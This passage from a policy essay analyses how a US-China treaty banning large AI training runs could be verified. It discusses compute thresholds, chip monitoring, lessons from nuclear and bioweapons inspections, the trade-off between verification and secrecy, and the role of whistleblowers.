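The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, makes a related objection that treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a category error. In its view, AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over its inputs: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. The description is fair, but most of these inputs can be counted, and advocates of a ban propose to count those. The objection is stronger as a point about economic cost. Unlike a cap on missiles, a cap on chips would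 restrain an industry that both governments regard as the basis of their future wealth.

### What the draft agreement would check

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is among the most detailed proposals for a ban. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition as the first members of an executive council, and each could check on the other through its own intelligence services as well as joint inspections.

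Governments would have to declare their AI chips. Because no government would trust another's list, intelligence agencies and police would also search for chips, using sales records, reports from owners, electricity consumption, informants and inspections of suspicious sites. The coalition would count new chips as they left the factories, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues reject relying on voluntary reports because, they write, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

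Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would establish whether the chips were running existing AI systems, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the work. Training runs would fall into three classes:

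| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, monitoring, and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit is strict. By the estimates Scher and colleagues use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would have been illegal, even though more advanced models already existed when they wrote.

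Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more efficient training because of the trend described above. This is the most contentious part of their plan. On the earlier assumptions, a small unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need about four years to do 10²⁴ operations. If the computing needed for the same result fell threefold a year for five years, the cluster could achieve it in about six days. Eventually consumer computers would be powerful enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Inspectors would interview researchers and treat an unfamiliar technique in an approved training run as a sign of forbidden research.

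The proposal most resembles the Convention on research, because inspectors would again have to judge its purpose. Thinking about algorithms takes no extra electricity, so power use would not reveal it, and permitted work on narrow AI tools would overlap with forbidden work on general ones. The negotiators of 1971 left research out of their ban altogether.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Ways of building AI that need much less computing would defeat the system. Methods that improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers might also defeat it, because they need no large training run. Scher and colleagues name secret state-backed projects inside the coalition as one of two main threats to the agreement, and say it is hard to predict how well their measures would work. Their proposal also leaves existing chips intact, so a country that openly left the treaty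 could start building quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might delay that country by a decade or more, but they judged that governments would be less likely to accept this.

They thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They also thought large secret government data centres probably did not exist yet, but warned that this could change as governments recognised the stakes. Both judgements were over a year old by December 2026, and the number of chips to find grows with every month of delay.

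### What nuclear inspections achieved

The best evidence that rivals can check one another's compliance comes from nuclear agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on the American and Soviet arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system that governments put into wide use has had no known major failure, and it detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

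Earlier, weaker systems did fail. International nuclear inspectors at first concentrated on the sites that governments declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in the 1980s and early 1990s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the shock led governments to strengthen the rules. In its 1987 declaration on germ laboratories, the Soviet Union listed the army's real sites but lied about the work done there. A system for AI would have to deal with both chips at secret sites and false accounts of what chips at known sites were doing.

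Baker concludes that checking large-scale AI training could become no harder than tasks already accomplished in arms control. He argues that nearly all governments have disclosed where their nuclear power plants are, and the superpowers told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons, so disclosing where data centres are should not be impossible. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what governments already accept for nuclear sites.

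This optimism depends on engineers first developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and on governments setting up a partial system early, with powers they could extend quickly. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. His argument also covers only AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. And a record of "no known failure" would not include a violation that nobody detected. An observer using the same standard in 1985 would have found no proven breach of the Convention.

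*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the long failure to detect Biopreparat to the Convention's lack of verification and its reliance on what governments reported about themselves. It concludes that an AI agreement will need strong inspection powers. The paper also repeats a high estimate of Biopreparat's staff and the doubtful missile claim, but its conclusion does not depend on either.

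It is probably right, though it goes too far if it implies that inspectors would have found the programme by themselves. The teams that visited Biopreparat in 1991 knew where to look because Pasechnik had told them. Wasil and colleagues describe a similar case in Iran, which began a secret programme while already subject to nuclear inspections. An opposition group exposed the programme in 2002, and inspectors then went in and established that Iran had broken its obligations. In both cases inspectors turned a tip into evidence. The Convention gave nobody the power to do that, so Western governments spent the 1980s with suspicions they could not test.

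### More assurance exposes more secrets

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for War on the Rocks, is less hopeful than Baker that governments would let inspectors in. He begins with the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

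He worries that trying to solve one verification problem makes another worse. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information would reveal how fast the country could expand its computing in a crisis and how a leading company organises its most valuable work. A government afraid of spying would therefore restrict what it shared. Its rival would then have doubts, and opponents of the agreement in the rival country would use those doubts to demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying.

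AI could speed up the cycle. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden run is also better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking records, so a government that hands over records today has to consider what its rival might uncover in them with future software. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor could make agreement less likely.

Daley proposes several ways to slow this cycle, though he does not expect to end it. One is "filterability", which means that inspectors learn only whether a country is complying, and the country can confirm that they learned nothing else. Chips might produce a cryptographic record proving that a run stayed below the limit without revealing what the run was for. Researchers have shown that they can measure and reduce leaks of extra information in six limited tasks. Daley says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile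 government. Three years after Baker listed this as a necessary preparation, it remained unfinished.

He also wants experts to test claims that a cheat could defeat the system, using scenarios agreed in advance, and wants others to repeat the tests independently. Opponents would then find it harder to raise a new technical objection each time an agreement came close. He wants joint technical testing to begin before the two sides' negotiating positions harden.

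The cycle is plausible, and something like it happened under the Convention, when Pfizer's experience in 1994 turned American drug companies against inspections and helped defeat the protocol of 2001. But it is not inevitable. Vaynman and Volpe report that American and Soviet officials both feared spying when they negotiated the INF Treaty of 1987, and agreed to highly intrusive inspections anyway, with a set end date. They accepted the risk of spying because they badly wanted the missiles gone. Daley likewise thinks that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

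He also argues convincingly that no technical test can determine when verification is good enough, because the answer depends on how much risk a government will tolerate. Kissinger could call the Convention's complaint procedure "adequate" partly because he thought the weapons hardly mattered. A president who believed that a single undetected project could end in catastrophe should set the standard far higher, and might find that no available form of verification met it.

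### What would depend on insiders

People exposed Biopreparat after satellites and laboratories had failed to, and Scher and colleagues expect to rely on people too. Few people have the necessary skills, so it is practical to interview many of them and to ask where a well-known researcher now works. But this also means there are fewer potential informants. Under the leak model applied earlier to the Soviet programme, a secret shared by 2,000 people has about a one in nine chance of coming out within fifteen years. A project would need even fewer people if AI systems took over more of the research.

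Whether those people would speak depends a good deal on where they live. In the United States, a California law in force since January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. A secret government project would come under the rules for classified work. Its staff could complain to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees of Congress, but they would risk prosecution under the Espionage Act if they went to a newspaper or a foreign inspector. American prosecutors charged Edward Snowden under that act, but newspapers still published material he gave them.

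China also encourages citizens to report some kinds of wrongdoing, and rewards people who report safety violations at work. But those complaints go to the authorities, and a scientist who objected to a state project would have no independent legislature or press to turn to. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, requires people with access to secrets to get permission to travel abroad, and restricts their travel and employment for a time after they leave the post. Passing state secrets to foreigners can bring life imprisonment, or death in the gravest cases. Pasechnik escaped similar controls only because his superiors sent him to France.

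An agreement that relied heavily on whistleblowers would therefore be better at detecting American cheating than Chinese cheating. The silence of Chinese scientists would be little evidence of compliance, so the United States would have to ask for more inspections, which China would regard as spying. The parties could promise to let citizens report violations to the inspectors without punishment. But both countries would first have to legalise a disclosure that they now treat as a serious crime, and a scientist in a secret project would have to believe the promise.

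Insiders may also speak too late. Pasechnik's evidence was useful after more than fourteen years because the laboratories were still there to visit. Daley points out that inspectors who detect a forbidden run only after the developers have trained and copied the model provide information but not a warning. In a breach involving loss of control, exposure at that stage hardly deters anyone, because the builder may already be too powerful to punish. A scientist who took as long as Pasechnik did to understand the project and find a way out would probably be reporting on a system that was already running.
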